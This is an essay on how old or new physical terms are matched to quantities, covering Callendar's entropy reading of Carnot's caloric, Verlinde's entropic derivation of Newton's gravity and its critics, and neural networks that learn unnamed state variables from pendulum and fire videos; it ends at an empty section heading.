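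Carnot compared the heat engine to a waterfall. In his theory, the work depends on how much caloric falls and how far, with the temperature difference as the height. All the caloric from the hot body reaches the cold one, just as all the water that enters a mill wheel at the top leaves at the bottom.

Carnot concluded that no engine can get more work from a given quantity of caloric than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, whatever substance it uses. If a better engine existed, part of its work could drive a reversible engine backwards and return the caloric to the hot body. The rest of the work would be gained with no net transfer of caloric, and the cycle could repeat for ever.

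### 1,000 joules between 400 and 300 kelvin

Suppose a reversible engine takes 1,000 joules of heat from a body at 400 kelvin and discharges into one at 300 kelvin. Modern thermodynamics gives it an efficiency of 1 − 300/400, or a quarter. So 250 joules become work and 750 reach the cold body. Dividing each quantity of heat by the temperature at which it crosses gives the entropy:

| "Caloric" stands for | Enters at 400 K | Leaves at 300 K | Work |
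|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1,000 J | 750 J | 250 J, equal to the heat that disappears |
| Entropy | 2.5 J/K | 2.5 J/K | 2.5 × 100 = 250 J |

If caloric is heat, a quarter of it disappears, but if it is entropy, all of it passes through the engine and the work equals the caloric multiplied by the fall in temperature. This equality holds exactly for any two temperatures. When entropy S enters at T₁ and leaves at T₂, the heat in is ST₁ and the heat out is ST₂, so the work is S(T₁ − T₂).

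Reading caloric as heat or as entropy makes almost no difference when the temperature fall is small. Between 400 and 399 kelvin, an ideal engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat, gives out 997.5 and turns 2.5 into work, so heat is conserved to within a quarter of a per cent. The fraction turned into work is the fall divided by the starting temperature. Carnot did his calculations for very small falls, where both readings work.

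Carnot's argument against a better engine also needs correcting if caloric is heat. Suppose the better engine turns 300 of its 1,000 joules into work and discharges 700. Using 250 joules of that work to run the reversible engine backwards takes 750 joules from the cold body and returns 1,000 to the hot one. This leaves 50 joules of work, but the cold body has lost a net 50 joules, so the combined machine creates no energy. Ruling it out requires a further law, that no engine can run merely by cooling one body. The entropy entry shows what would be wrong with the machine, since the better engine would take in 2.5 J/K and discharge only 2.33 J/K.

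### Callendar's reading and Carnot's data

The British physicist Hugh Callendar proposed reading Carnot's caloric as entropy in a presidential address to the Physical Society of London in February 1911, printed in a volume dated 1910. Callendar (1910), in *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle*, wrote that "entropy was merely caloric under another name". He proposed a unit for this quantity, the carnot, equal to one joule per kelvin.

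The caloric theory assumed that taking a body from one state to another requires the same quantity of caloric by every route. Suppose a mole of helium warms from 300 to 400 kelvin and doubles its volume through slow, reversible changes. Warming it first and then letting it expand at a constant 400 kelvin takes 3,552 joules of heat. Letting it expand at 300 kelvin and then warming it takes 2,976 joules, because the gas does less work when it expands at the lower temperature. The entropy rises by 9.35 J/K either way, so the assumption holds for entropy but not for heat.

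From this assumption Carnot derived a formula equivalent to work = caloric × fall in temperature, for a gas whose specific heat at constant volume does not depend on its volume. He made little use of it. François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard had wrongly reported in 1813 that the specific heat of air falls as the pressure rises, and Carnot's own figures seemed to conflict with the formula too. The third column below gives the work he calculated for each kilocalorie of heat and each degree of fall. A kilogram-metre is the work needed to raise one kilogram by one metre.

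| Substance | Temperature | Kilogram-metres per kilocalorie per degree | The same × absolute temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0 °C | 1.395 | 381 |
| Steam | 0 °C | 1.290 | 352 |
| Steam | 78.7 °C | 1.212 | 426 |
| Alcohol vapour | 78.7 °C | 1.230 | 433 |
| Steam | 100 °C | 1.112 | 415 |

Steam and alcohol agree to within 1.5% at 78.7 °C, which supports Carnot's claim that the working substance doesn't matter. The comparison holds whether caloric is read as heat or as entropy, because the two are proportional at a single temperature.

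Comparing different temperatures does depend on which reading is used. The third column would be constant if a kilocalorie were a fixed quantity of entropy, while the last column should be constant, at 427 according to accurate data, if it is a fixed quantity of energy. Neither column is constant in Carnot's data. Callendar observed that the two vary by about the same amount in opposite directions, so the measurements of 1824 could not have shown which reading was right.

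Carnot's calculations show more clearly than his data do whether his caloric was heat or entropy. To get the figure for steam at 100 °C, he divided 611 kilogram-metres of work by a latent heat of 550 kilocalories. A latent heat comes from a calorimeter, which measures heat by the warming of water or the melting of ice, so the quantity he used was heat.

### La Mer and Kuhn on Carnot's words

In 1954 the chemist Victor La Mer went further than Callendar and claimed that Carnot had meant something like entropy. Nava Reza (2004), in *Algunas consideraciones físicas, históricas y pedagógicas sobre la termodinámica de Carnot*, recounts the dispute that followed in the *American Journal of Physics*. La Mer blamed translators for rendering *feu*, *chaleur* and *calorique* all as "heat". He pointed out that Carnot wrote of a *chute d'eau* (waterfall) and a *chute de calorique* (fall of caloric),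 but never of a *chute de chaleur* (fall of heat). La Mer inferred that Carnot had at least an intuitive idea of entropy, and that *calorique* should be read as entropy and *chaleur* as heat.

Thomas Kuhn replied in 1955, seven years before he published his argument about the word "mass". He defended the way Carnot's nineteenth-century successors had read Carnot's work. He thought the material theory of heat had led Carnot to misstate the foundations of thermodynamics, but that this error, visible only in retrospect, did not diminish Carnot's stature as an original investigator.

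Carnot's text favours Kuhn's reading. In a footnote Carnot wrote that he used "quantity of caloric" and "quantity of heat" interchangeably, and he assumed readers knew how to measure them with a calorimeter. In one sentence of the passage on steam that Nava Reza reproduces, he spoke of giving heat to two bodies and called them reservoirs of caloric. He also wrote that calorimetric experiments had verified his axiom that a body contains its original quantity of heat when it returns to its original state. La Mer's observation about *chute* may be correct, but consistent word choice in one metaphor is weak evidence of a second concept.

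Callendar's proposal doesn't depend on what Carnot meant, because a dictionary can match a term to a quantity that the term's author had never thought of, as Field's did for Newton's "mass". But the proposal does have to work for the other experiments that the caloric theory explained.

### Melting ice, mixed water and friction

Callendar described one such experiment. Steam condenses at 100 °C on one side of a metal partition, and ice melts at 0 °C on the other. Condensing a gram of steam releases 6 carnots of entropy, and melting a gram of ice absorbs 1.2. If entropy were conserved, each gram of steam would melt 5 grams of ice. Calorimetry shows it melts about 6.8, because condensing a gram of steam releases 540 calories and melting a gram of ice absorbs 79.5. So about 8.2 carnots reach the ice for every 6 that leave the steam.

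Mixing water leads to the same conclusion and takes only a kettle and a thermometer. A kilogram at 80 °C and a kilogram at 20 °C settle at 50 °C, as they should if caloric is heat and is conserved. If entropy were conserved, they would settle at 48.6 °C, the geometric mean of their starting absolute temperatures. A reversible engine running between the two kilograms until their temperatures matched would leave them at 48.6 °C and deliver about 11,700 joules of work. Without the engine, that energy stays in the water and makes it 1.4 degrees warmer.

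The following table compares these and other processes:

| Process | Heat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible engine, 400 K to 300 K | 1,000 J in, 750 J out | 2.5 J/K in, 2.5 J/K out |
| Conduction of 1,000 J, 400 K to 300 K | 1,000 J leaves, 1,000 J arrives | 2.5 J/K leaves, 3.33 J/K arrives |
| Mixing the two kilograms of water | 126 kJ lost, 126 kJ gained | 372 J/K lost, 408 J/K gained |
| Stirring water at 300 K with 1,000 J of work | Water warms as if 1,000 J had entered | 3.33 J/K appears |
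| A mole of ideal gas rushing into a vacuum and doubling its volume | None in or out | 5.76 J/K appears |

Friction contradicts the conservation of caloric, whether caloric is read as heat or as entropy. In 1798 Count Rumford brought 26.5 pounds of cold water to the boil in two and a half hours with a blunt boring tool, which ground off only about 270 grams of metal. The supply of heat seemed inexhaustible. Mendoza (1961) notes in *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* that the usual histories credit this experiment and Humphry Davy's melting of ice by rubbing with destroying the basis of the caloric theory, although half a century passed before James Joule accurately measured how much work produces a given quantity of heat.

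No single reading of "caloric" makes it conserved in both the engine and the calorimeter. Reading it as entropy in engines and heat in calorimeters would make each law true, but the word would then change meaning within a single theory, because Carnot's steam calculation divides an engine's work by a latent heat measured with a calorimeter. This supports the rule that one reading must hold in every experiment the old theory covered. Anyone who changes the reading to rescue one law has to retest the others with it.

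The theory's claim that "nothing creates or destroys caloric" is also false on Field's account of partial reference, because it is false for both heat and entropy. The engine converts some heat into work, and mixing the water creates entropy.

Callendar obeyed the rule by matching caloric to entropy everywhere and changing the law instead, so that the total caloric in a system can grow but cannot shrink unless heat leaves. When caloric falls to a lower temperature by conduction, the increase equals the wasted work divided by the lower temperature. For the 1,000 joules in the table, this is 250/300, or 0.83 J/K. His amended law is correct, but it is the second law of thermodynamics and no longer Carnot's theory. He still claimed that the theory's "only defect" was to treat the units of the calorimeter as units of caloric. That is too generous, because the theory would predict 5 grams of melted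 ice if he corrected the units but kept conservation.

### The Karlsruhe physics course

The Karlsruhe physics course later brought the entropy reading into German classrooms. Friedrich Herrmann's textbook for the course introduces entropy as what people colloquially call heat, and measures it in a unit called the Carnot. In February 2013, thirteen reviewers commissioned by the German Physical Society condemned the course in *Gutachten über den Karlsruher Physikkurs* (Bartelmann, Bühler and colleagues, 2013). They called equating entropy with heat an elementary error, since the two have different units and so cannot be the same quantity. They also objected to a picture of a hot body warming a cold one, whose caption mentions only that entropy flows across. The caption leaves out the increase in total entropy, which determines the direction of the process.

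The reviewers' criticism of the course's account of free expansion is less convincing. According to the textbook, the new entropy warms the gas, the expansion cools it, and the two effects cancel. The reviewers replied that neither effect occurs. But the temperature of a gas is a function of its entropy and volume, so a calculation can change them one at a time. For a mole of helium, adding 5.76 J/K at fixed volume multiplies the absolute temperature by 1.59, and doubling the volume at fixed entropy multiplies it by 0.63, which gives a product of 1. The reviewers were right that the cancellation is no accident, although the textbook could leave readers thinking it is. The gas does no work and receives no heat, so its energy stays the same, and the temperature of an ideal gas depends only on its energy.

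Defenders of the course replied that it connects entropy only with the everyday word "heat", never uses the word as a technical term, and correctly states that the energy flow is the temperature times the entropy flow. This answers the charge of bad physics fairly well. But the everyday word is still a poor basis for an entry, because people also use it for temperature and for the energy they buy to warm a house.

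According to *Standpunkt*, a commentary from the German science teachers' association, Herrmann replied to the reviewers within two weeks. The reviewers rejected his arguments, and the Society's board urged the state education ministries to follow the report, which advised against any use of the course. After two Regensburg professors criticised the report, one of the reviewers debated them. *Protokoll eines Streitgesprächs über das DPG-Gutachten zum Karlsruher Physikkurs* (Hüfner, Strunk and Rincke, 2013) records the debate.

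### What the entropy entry recovers

The best argument for reading caloric as entropy is that it explains Carnot's success. Meyn argued in *A Contemporary View on Carnot’s Réflexions* (2024) that Carnot's book is a correct introduction to heat engines once entropy replaces *calorique*, though this means passing over some of its details. Carnot's main results concern reversible engines, which conserve entropy, so he could reason correctly from a conserved fluid even though the heat he measured was not conserved. The amended theory also meets Schaffner's requirements for a reduction, since it corrects the old theory and shows where it went wrong.

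Lervig's *On the structure of Carnot's theory of heat* (1972) identifies a heat function and a work function in both Carnot's theory and thermodynamics. In thermodynamics, the work function, energy, is conserved, and irreversible processes increase the heat function, entropy. In Carnot's theory, the heat function is conserved, and irreversible processes decrease the work function. When 1,000 joules leave a body at 400 kelvin by conduction to a body at 300 kelvin, Carnot's theory, with caloric read as entropy, predicts that 2.5 J/K arrives at the cold body and 250 joules vanish. In fact, all 1,000 joules arrive, with 3.33 J/K of entropy.

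Reading caloric as entropy can also suggest new questions. Callendar argued that if caloric is a real quantity in a body, the body must contain a finite amount of it, which must vanish at absolute zero. Specific heats must then fall towards zero as the temperature approaches absolute zero, and he noted that recent experiments were confirming this. Einstein had already predicted the same for solids from quantum theory in 1907, so the result doesn't support Callendar's approach alone. But it did test the entropy reading outside the engine, on measurements that nobody had used to choose that reading.

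## Verlinde's derivation of Newton's law of gravity

Callendar recovered Carnot's results by matching an old word to entropy. A century later, the physicist Erik Verlinde tried to explain gravity through entropy. In *On the Origin of Gravity and the Laws of Newton* (2010), he derived Newton's law of gravitation from a few assumptions about information and temperature, without assuming a gravitational force.

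Verlinde concluded that gravity is an entropic force, like the pull of a stretched polymer. A chain of freely jointed links has many more coiled arrangements than straight ones, so random thermal motion draws its ends together even though the links don't attract one another. The force equals the temperature times the entropy gained per metre moved. His critics say he got Newton's law because the way he matched quantities already contained it.

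### Six inputs and the algebra

Verlinde imagines a closed surface, or holographic screen, around a mass M. The screen holds a finite number of bits, which encode everything inside it. A particle of mass m is just outside the screen, at a distance R from the centre. The inputs are:

1. When the particle moves a distance Δx towards the screen, the screen's entropy rises by ΔS = 2πk·mcΔx/ħ.
2. The force F on the particle satisfies FΔx = TΔS.
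3. A screen of area A has N = Ac³/(Għ) bits.
4. The bits share the energy equally, so E = ½NkT.
5. The energy is E = Mc².
6. The screen is a sphere, so A = 4πR².

The last four give the temperature:

T = 2Mc²/(Nk) = ħGM/(2πkcR²).

The first two give F = T × 2πkmc/ħ, so

F = [ħGM/(2πkcR²)] × [2πkmc/ħ] = GMm/R².

Planck's constant ħ, Boltzmann's constant k, the speed of light c and the factor 2π all cancel. At the Earth's surface, T is 4.0 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin, and the entropy for a one-kilogram body changes by 2.5 × 10²⁰ joules per kelvin per metre. The product is 9.8 newtons, the body's weight. If ħ were a thousand times larger, the temperature would be a thousand times higher and the entropy change a thousand times smaller, but the weight would be the same. Verlinde acknowledges this and treats ħ as an auxiliary quantity whose value he can choose at will. Weighing a body therefore tests only the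 product of temperature and entropy change. (Campbell's theory of metals is the extreme case, since there the dictionary supplies the whole law.)

Verlinde also wrote of his result, "It had to work, partly for dimensional reasons". Once ħ and c have cancelled, the only force that can be formed from G, M, m and R is GMm/R², possibly multiplied by a function of M/m. *Entropic force, noncommutative gravity and ungravity* (2010) raises the suspicion that the assumptions merely justify such manipulations of units. Verlinde answers that the force is also the same whichever surface of constant potential he uses as the screen, which units alone do not guarantee.

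### Inputs with support and inputs chosen to fit

Most of the independent support comes from black holes. Jacob Bekenstein proposed in the 1970s that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, and Stephen Hawking calculated its temperature. William Unruh found that an observer with acceleration a should measure a temperature of ħa/(2πkc), which equals Verlinde's T when a = GM/R². These results are well established in theory, although nobody has measured the temperature of a black hole.

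| Input | Independent support | What Verlinde added |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy change | Bekenstein's argument about a particle near a horizon | Applied it to any screen and chose the factor 2π |
| Force and entropy | Polymers, osmosis | Assumed that gravity has a heat bath |
| Number of bits | Black-hole entropy, kAc³/(4Għ) | Applied it to any screen and defined G by it |
| Equal sharing of energy | Holds for a black hole with this N and Hawking's temperature | Applied it to any screen |
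| E = Mc² | Special relativity | Nothing |
| A = 4πR² | Geometry | Nothing |

In Bekenstein's argument, a particle of mass m becomes part of the black hole when it comes within ħ/(mc) of the horizon. As Schimmoller, McCaul and colleagues (2020) explain in *Decoherence-Free Entropic Gravity*, this adds one bit of uncertainty, or an entropy of k ln 2. Verlinde's value, 2πk, is about nine times as large. Using k ln 2 with Unruh's temperature would give a force of 0.11ma instead of ma. Verlinde acknowledges that he chose the factor 2π to obtain Newton's second law.

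The constant G is equally adjustable. Verlinde introduces it as a new constant in the formula for N and later identifies it with Newton's constant, so the derivation does not predict how strong gravity is. He could have taken G from the formula for black-hole entropy instead, but physicists derived that formula from general relativity, which already contains Newton's constant. In four dimensions of space, he has to multiply N by ¾ for G to match Newton's constant.

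Applying black-hole formulas to ordinary surfaces also conflicts with Bekenstein's proposed limit on entropy. If a screen around the Earth had the entropy of a horizon of the same area, that entropy would be about 700 million times the limit for a body of the Earth's size and energy. Verlinde notes the conflict and suggests that rescaling ħ might remove it.

### A different number of bits

Combining the first five inputs gives F = 4πc³Mm/(ħN), where distance enters only through N. Suppose N grows as some other power of R, with its constant adjusted so that the Earth still takes a year to orbit the Sun. The algebra works as before, but Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun, has a different period:

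| N grows as | Force falls as | Jupiter's period |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1/R | 5.2 years |
| R² | 1/R² | 11.9 years |
| R³ | 1/R³ | 27 years |

Jupiter's actual period is 11.9 years. This supports the assumption that N is proportional to area, but not the assumptions about entropy or temperature, because any fixed amount spread evenly over a sphere thins out as 1/R², as light from a lamp does. The other features of Newton's law also each come from a single input. The force is proportional to m because the entropy change is, and to M because the energy is.

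The same method can show what any derivation tests: one input is changed while the others are kept fixed, to see which features of the result change. If an input that the theorist was free to choose alone determines a feature, recovering that feature is no evidence for the rest of the theory.

Physicists who favour Verlinde's approach have in effect carried out this test. If the energy of the bits is proportional to NT² instead of NT, the temperature is proportional to √M/R, and so is the force on a given particle. Modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), a proposal that explains the rotation of galaxies without dark matter, has the same force law for very weak gravity. *Cosmological Implications of Modified Entropic Gravity* (2025) and *Relativistic MOND Theory from Modified Entropic Gravity* (2025) both derive MOND from temperature-dependent corrections to the equal sharing of energy. *MOND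 Theory and Thermodynamics of Spacetime* (2025) changes the entropy formula instead and gets another modified law. *Resolving Galactic and Cluster Dynamics Without Dark Matter* (2026) reviews several entropy formulas and finds that each gives a different force law. This flexibility may help the search for new theories, but it makes the recovery of Newton's law less impressive.

### Hossenfelder, Roveto and Muñoz, and Visser

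Hossenfelder (2010), in *Comments on and Comments on Comments on Verlinde's paper*, reversed the argument by starting from Newton's potential. She defined the temperature as proportional to the potential's slope, and the entropy as proportional to the potential times the area of the surface on which it is constant, and recovered Verlinde's force law. She argued that with these definitions the Newtonian and thermodynamic descriptions imply each other, and that the bits, the equal sharing of energy and the rule for ΔS are unnecessary.

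Hossenfelder's rewriting also works for electric charges, but the word "entropy" fits them badly. When two equal masses come together from far apart, the total area of a distant surface of constant potential doubles, so the entropy rises as they attract. Equal and opposite charges also attract, but the area, and with it the entropy, shrinks to zero as they come together. She concluded that the entropic description is a reinterpretation, and would become interesting only where it might hold and Newton's law might not.

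For masses of any shape, Verlinde adds up the temperature over a screen, which gives the enclosed mass, and infers Poisson's equation. Roveto and Muñoz (2012), in *A Challenge to Entropic Gravity*, showed that this does not follow, because his screens are surfaces of constant potential Φ. The equation

∇²Φ + u·∇f(Φ) = 4πGρ

passes the same test for any function f and any field u that has no sources. In the simplest case, f(Φ) is Φ and u is constant. The potential of a star is then −GM/r in one direction and −(GM/r)e^(−ur) in the opposite one. No astronomer would accept a star whose pull depends on direction in this way, yet the equation satisfies Verlinde's condition on every screen. It is a negative control that passes.

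Visser (2011), in *Conservative entropic forces*, showed that any force with a potential Φ can take the entropic form. Choose a steadily rising function f and constants T₀ and E₀ = kT₀, and set

S = k f(−Φ/E₀) and T = T₀/f′(−Φ/E₀).

Multiplying the entropy gradient by T cancels the slope of f and leaves the right force. If f(x) = x, the temperature is the same everywhere and the entropy is proportional to the potential. This works for gravity, electricity and springs.

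The form imposes one condition, that the temperature be constant wherever the potential is constant. Verlinde's choices violate it because his temperature depends on acceleration. Suppose two stars of equal mass M are separated by a distance 2d. Their pulls cancel at the midpoint, so the temperature there is zero. A point 0.62d beyond either star, on the line through both, has the same potential but an acceleration of 2.76GM/d². Visser found that the two entries agree only in cases of high symmetry, such as a single spherical mass. To keep both entries, he needed a separate temperature and entropy for each ordered pair of bodies, which means 72 of each for the Sun and eight planets.

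Verlinde's treatment of general mass distributions lets the temperature vary across a screen and adds up the contributions, which seems to avoid this contradiction. But to find the entropy change, he has to solve Poisson's equation for the displaced particles, so the derivation uses Newton's theory as an input.

### Neutrons above a mirror

Archil Kobakhidze argued that an experiment had already refuted entropic gravity. Very slow neutrons falling onto a horizontal mirror can occupy only certain quantum states, and the lowest should extend 13.7 micrometres above the mirror. In the experiment, neutrons passed between the mirror and an absorber above it, and hardly any got through until the gap was about that high. The measured height of 12.2 ± 0.7 (statistical) ± 1.8 (systematic) micrometres agreed with standard theory.

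In *Gravity is not an entropic force*, Kobakhidze (2010) assigned Verlinde's entropy change to the neutron itself. Moving the neutron upwards would then turn a definite quantum state into a random mixture. Under his modified equation, the neutron's state extends only about 10⁻¹⁵ metres above the mirror, so neutrons would pass through gaps far narrower than those that stopped them in experiments.

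Chaichian, Oksanen and Tureanu (2011), in *On gravity as an entropic force*, replied that the entropy change belongs to the screen. Raising a screen around the Earth by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres adds some 10⁶² bits whether or not a neutron is present. The standard calculation needs only Newton's potential, which the entropic theory also provides, so they called the theory a reformulation of Newton's and expected both to give the same result. A difference could appear when a neutron drops to a lower state by emitting a graviton, a quantum of gravity, but this is predicted to happen only about once every 10⁷⁷ seconds.

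Kobakhidze (2011), in *Once more*, answered that the screen that has absorbed the neutron and the screen with the neutron outside describe the same system, so their entropies must match. He added that, under his equation, neutrons would also not produce the interference patterns that physicists observe. He dismissed Hossenfelder's temperature and entropy as mathematical symbols without physical meaning.

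The neutron data could not settle this argument because Verlinde did not specify how his theory's variables correspond to the quantum state of a neutron. Kobakhidze supplied a correspondence under which the theory contradicts the data, but his critics preferred one that makes the theory indistinguishable from Newton's in this experiment.

Schimmoller and colleagues built an explicit model in which gravity acts on the neutron as a random environment. They criticised Kobakhidze's equation for using a method that physicists have abandoned as inconsistent. Their model has a free parameter σ and fits data from a later neutron experiment, qBounce, if σ is at least about 250. As σ goes to infinity, the model becomes ordinary gravity, so results that agree with ordinary gravity can only raise the minimum σ, not refute the model. For any finite σ, however, the model predicts that particles slowly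 gain energy and lose quantum coherence, and laboratories could look for both effects.

### The 2016 extension to galaxies

Verlinde's 2016 theory makes different predictions from Newton's. It adds a contribution to the entropy that grows with volume and is associated with dark energy. Visible matter displaces this dark energy, which produces extra gravity where astronomers usually infer dark matter. For a compact mass with Newtonian acceleration g_B, the extra acceleration is g_D = √(a₀g_B/6), where a₀ is c times the Hubble constant, about 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s².

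*First test of Verlinde's theory of Emergent Gravity using Weak Gravitational Lensing* (2016) compared this prediction with the slight distortion that galaxies cause in the images of more distant ones. It used 33,613 isolated galaxies in about 180 square degrees of sky and found good agreement in four ranges of stellar mass, without adjusting any parameter. The theory did not explain how light bends, so the researchers took the background cosmology from the standard model. *The Weak Lensing Radial Acceleration Relation* (2021) extended these measurements to accelerations about a hundred times lower than rotation curves reach and again found agreement.

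These are better tests than the recovery of Newton's law, because the lensing data could have contradicted Verlinde's theory. But MOND also fits the 2021 data, and standard dark-matter models predict the observed behaviour too. The value of a₀ is also less surprising than it looks, because physicists had known for decades that MOND's characteristic acceleration, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², is close to a sixth of c times the Hubble constant.

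*Emergence of Spacetime* (2020), a review, reports that the theory agrees with many galaxy rotation curves but not with those of dwarf galaxies. Verlinde added the accelerations g_B and g_D, but *Comment on "Inconsistencies in Verlinde's emergent gravity"* (2020) argues that the total should be √(g_B² + g_D²), which is 29% lower when the two are equal.

*Comparison of MOND and Verlinde's emergent gravity in dwarf spheroidals* (2026) uses the revised formula and reports that rotation curves favour an a₀ of 5.41 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², about a fifth below the value above. For dwarf spheroidals (small, faint galaxies), the theory then matches the observed accelerations better than MOND does. Theoretical arguments support both changes, but the 2016 agreement was with the original formula and may not hold for the revised one.

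### Work in 2025 and 2026

Physicists still disagree about whether the 2010 derivation explains anything. The review *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026) presents it as reversing the usual logic by deriving the force law from a description of information. *Classical spacetime as a gravitational condensate* (2026) calls the programme untenable. Its best evidence is Wang and Braunstein's test of whether Verlinde's screens obey an analogue of the first law of thermodynamics. They found that horizons obey it and surfaces just outside them nearly do, but ordinary surfaces do so only if they are spherically symmetric. Visser found, by a different argument, that the derivation works for a single spherical mass but fails for most other arrangements. *Classical spacetime* also objects that Verlinde uses Unruh's relativistic formula to derive a non-relativistic law, but this objection is weaker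 because relativistic theories have low-speed limits.

According to *Minimum spacetime length and the thermodynamics of spacetime* (2025), the main difficulty is that gravity is conservative, so a falling body can in principle return to its starting point with no energy lost. *Inconsistencies in Verlinde's emergent gravity* (2017), by De-Chang Dai and Dejan Stojkovic, argued that a reversible fall cannot increase entropy and so cannot have an entropic cause. The polymer is a counterexample, because when it contracts slowly at constant temperature, its entropy rises by as much as its surroundings' entropy falls, and the process is reversible.

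Carney, Karydas and colleagues (2025), in *On the quantum mechanics of entropic forces*, replaced the unspecified screen with explicit quantum models. One model uses a set of two-state systems at temperature T, whose energy levels have a spacing f that depends on the distance r between two masses. The force is proportional to T² times the slope of 1/f. Choosing 1/f = λ + ℓ²/r, where λ and ℓ are constant lengths, gives Newton's law. They point out that other choices of f would give any other conservative central force, so the inverse square is an input here too.

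In their second model, a lattice of two-state systems fills space, and the force follows Newton's law only at distances much larger than the lattice spacing. At a hundred times the spacing, the potential energy is still 1.3% weaker than Newton's.

Both models also predict effects that Newton's law does not. In the first, matching the strength of gravity fixes only the product of T and ℓ, and λ has no effect on the average force. Random fluctuations in the force depend on these quantities in other ways, so measuring the fluctuations could separate their values. Carney and colleagues also calculate how quickly a mass in two places at once would lose its quantum coherence, and whether gravity could entangle two masses. They expect existing observations and near-term experiments to distinguish some of their models from ordinary quantum gravity, although for some parameter values the predictions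 are the same.

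## Variables found by machine learning and the attempt to name them

Verlinde and his critics disagreed about which expressions to call temperature and entropy, but people had written down all the candidates. Since 2018, researchers have also built neural networks that learn unnamed variables from data. People then have to work out which known quantities, if any, these variables match.

### A law-finder that started from angles and velocities

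Earlier programs searched for laws among variables that people supplied. In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, Kramer traces this work to BACON, a program from the 1970s. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a better-known example, which varied and recombined formulas and kept those that scored best against motion-tracking data. It found the energy function of a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), such software worked only if someone had already identified the variables, which for the double pendulum are the arms' angles and angular velocities.

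Schmidt and Lipson claimed that their program used no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, objected that the scoring rule contained the physics. Their complaint was about built-in laws, not built-in variables. For a formula f and two of its variables x and y, the published rule compares the measured ratio dx/dy with

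(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx).

The top line is the bottom line multiplied by dx/dy, so the two ratios agree for any f. Every formula therefore gets a perfect score, even meaningless ones.

Since the program did find sensible laws, Hillar and Sommer inferred that it had used a different rule from the published one. If y is the velocity that belongs to x, the rule they proposed requires y ∂f/∂x + (dy/dt) ∂f/∂y to be zero, which follows from Hamilton's equations of motion. Energy satisfies this condition, but so does any function of energy, such as its square. Their charge is weaker for a system with one coordinate, because the condition then requires only that f stay constant. With several coordinates, the rule applies the condition to each coordinate and its velocity separately, which conservation alone doesn't imply. Hillar and Sommer proved their claim about the published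 rule, but their account of the rule Schmidt and Lipson actually used is a conjecture. *Science* rejected their comment.

### From video to four numbers

Chen, Huang, Lipson and colleagues tried to find a system's variables from videos instead of supplying them in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021; journal version 2022). They filmed a real double pendulum 100 times, kept 11 seconds of each recording and shrank the frames to 128 × 128 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each frame is a list of 49,152 numbers, but the motion depends on only four: the angle and angular velocity of each arm.

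Their method has three steps:

1. A network receives consecutive frames, since a single picture doesn't show velocity, and predicts what comes next. It has to pass everything it needs for the prediction through a narrow layer, which holds 64 numbers in one version.
2. An algorithm by Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel estimates how many variables lie behind those 64 numbers. It treats each set of 64 as a point and looks at how the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance takes in about twice as many points if they lie along a curve, four times as many if they lie on a surface, and 16 times as many if four variables can change independently.
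3. A second network compresses the 64 numbers into the estimated number of variables and reconstructs the 64 from them.

The estimated number of variables for the double pendulum was 4.71, which Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, four. For a double pendulum whose upper arm is a spring, the estimate was 5.34, and the same rule gave six, which is correct. Ordinary rounding would have given five in both cases. An even number is reasonable because every position in mechanics has a corresponding velocity, but someone who knew no mechanics would have had no reason to expect an even number.

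The group then tried to name the four variables. Columbia Engineering reported that two of them loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The group compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations, and found no good match. The preprint and its appendix don't include this comparison, so it is hard to say how closely the first two variables matched the angles.

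The appendix describes a different test, on the version with a spring, of how well all six variables together determine each familiar quantity. The typical errors were about 8° for the spring's angle, 14° for the lower arm's angle and 163° per second for the lower arm's angular velocity. When Chen and colleagues instead used a standard linear method to reduce the 64 numbers to six, the errors were 14°, 28° and 397° per second. So the network's variables contain a good deal of information about angles and velocities, even if no single variable stands for one of them.

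Kramer adds that the discovered variables have no units and that an expert still has to interpret them. Units would help match them to known quantities. For example, angular velocity is measured per unit of time, so its value doubles if that unit doubles, but a network's raw output includes no such information.

### Counting the variables of a fire

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to three systems for which nobody knows the right number of variables. Huang (2023), in *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data*, a talk by one of the co-authors, lists their estimates. Zhang and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, later recounted the same systems with a different network and a different counting algorithm:

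| System | Known number | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and Lipson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 4.02 |
| Double pendulum with spring | 6 | 5.34 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 7.57 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 7.89 | 4.99 |
| Fire | Unknown | 24.70 | 8.01 |

Rounding to even numbers gives the eight, eight and 24 variables that Columbia Engineering announced in 2022. The recount roughly halves the air dancer's number and cuts the fire's by two thirds. These changes are far larger than the stated uncertainties, 0.13 and 0.33 for the air dancer. Zhang and Lipson also list values for the older type of network, 4.29 for the air dancer and 5.05 for the lava lamp. These are close to their own values, so the counting algorithm probably accounts for most of the difference.

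Chen and colleagues tested five algorithms for estimating the number of variables on the six systems with known answers, and preferred Levina and Bickel's because it did best overall. The five estimates ranged from 2.19 to 6.33 for a disc moving steadily round a circle, which needs two variables. Choosing an algorithm by its results on known systems is sensible, but none of those systems has more than six variables, so we can infer little from them about the accuracy of a count of 24.

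The count also depends on the recording as much as on the object. The air dancer was a desk toy with a 30-centimetre figure, and on its normal 9-volt supply it soon stood upright and stopped dancing. The researchers lowered the voltage to 6.7 volts to keep it moving. The fire data came from a single hour-long YouTube video. At 128 × 128 pixels, the video shows variables such as gas temperature only through their effect on the visible flames.

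### Why good predictions leave the variables open

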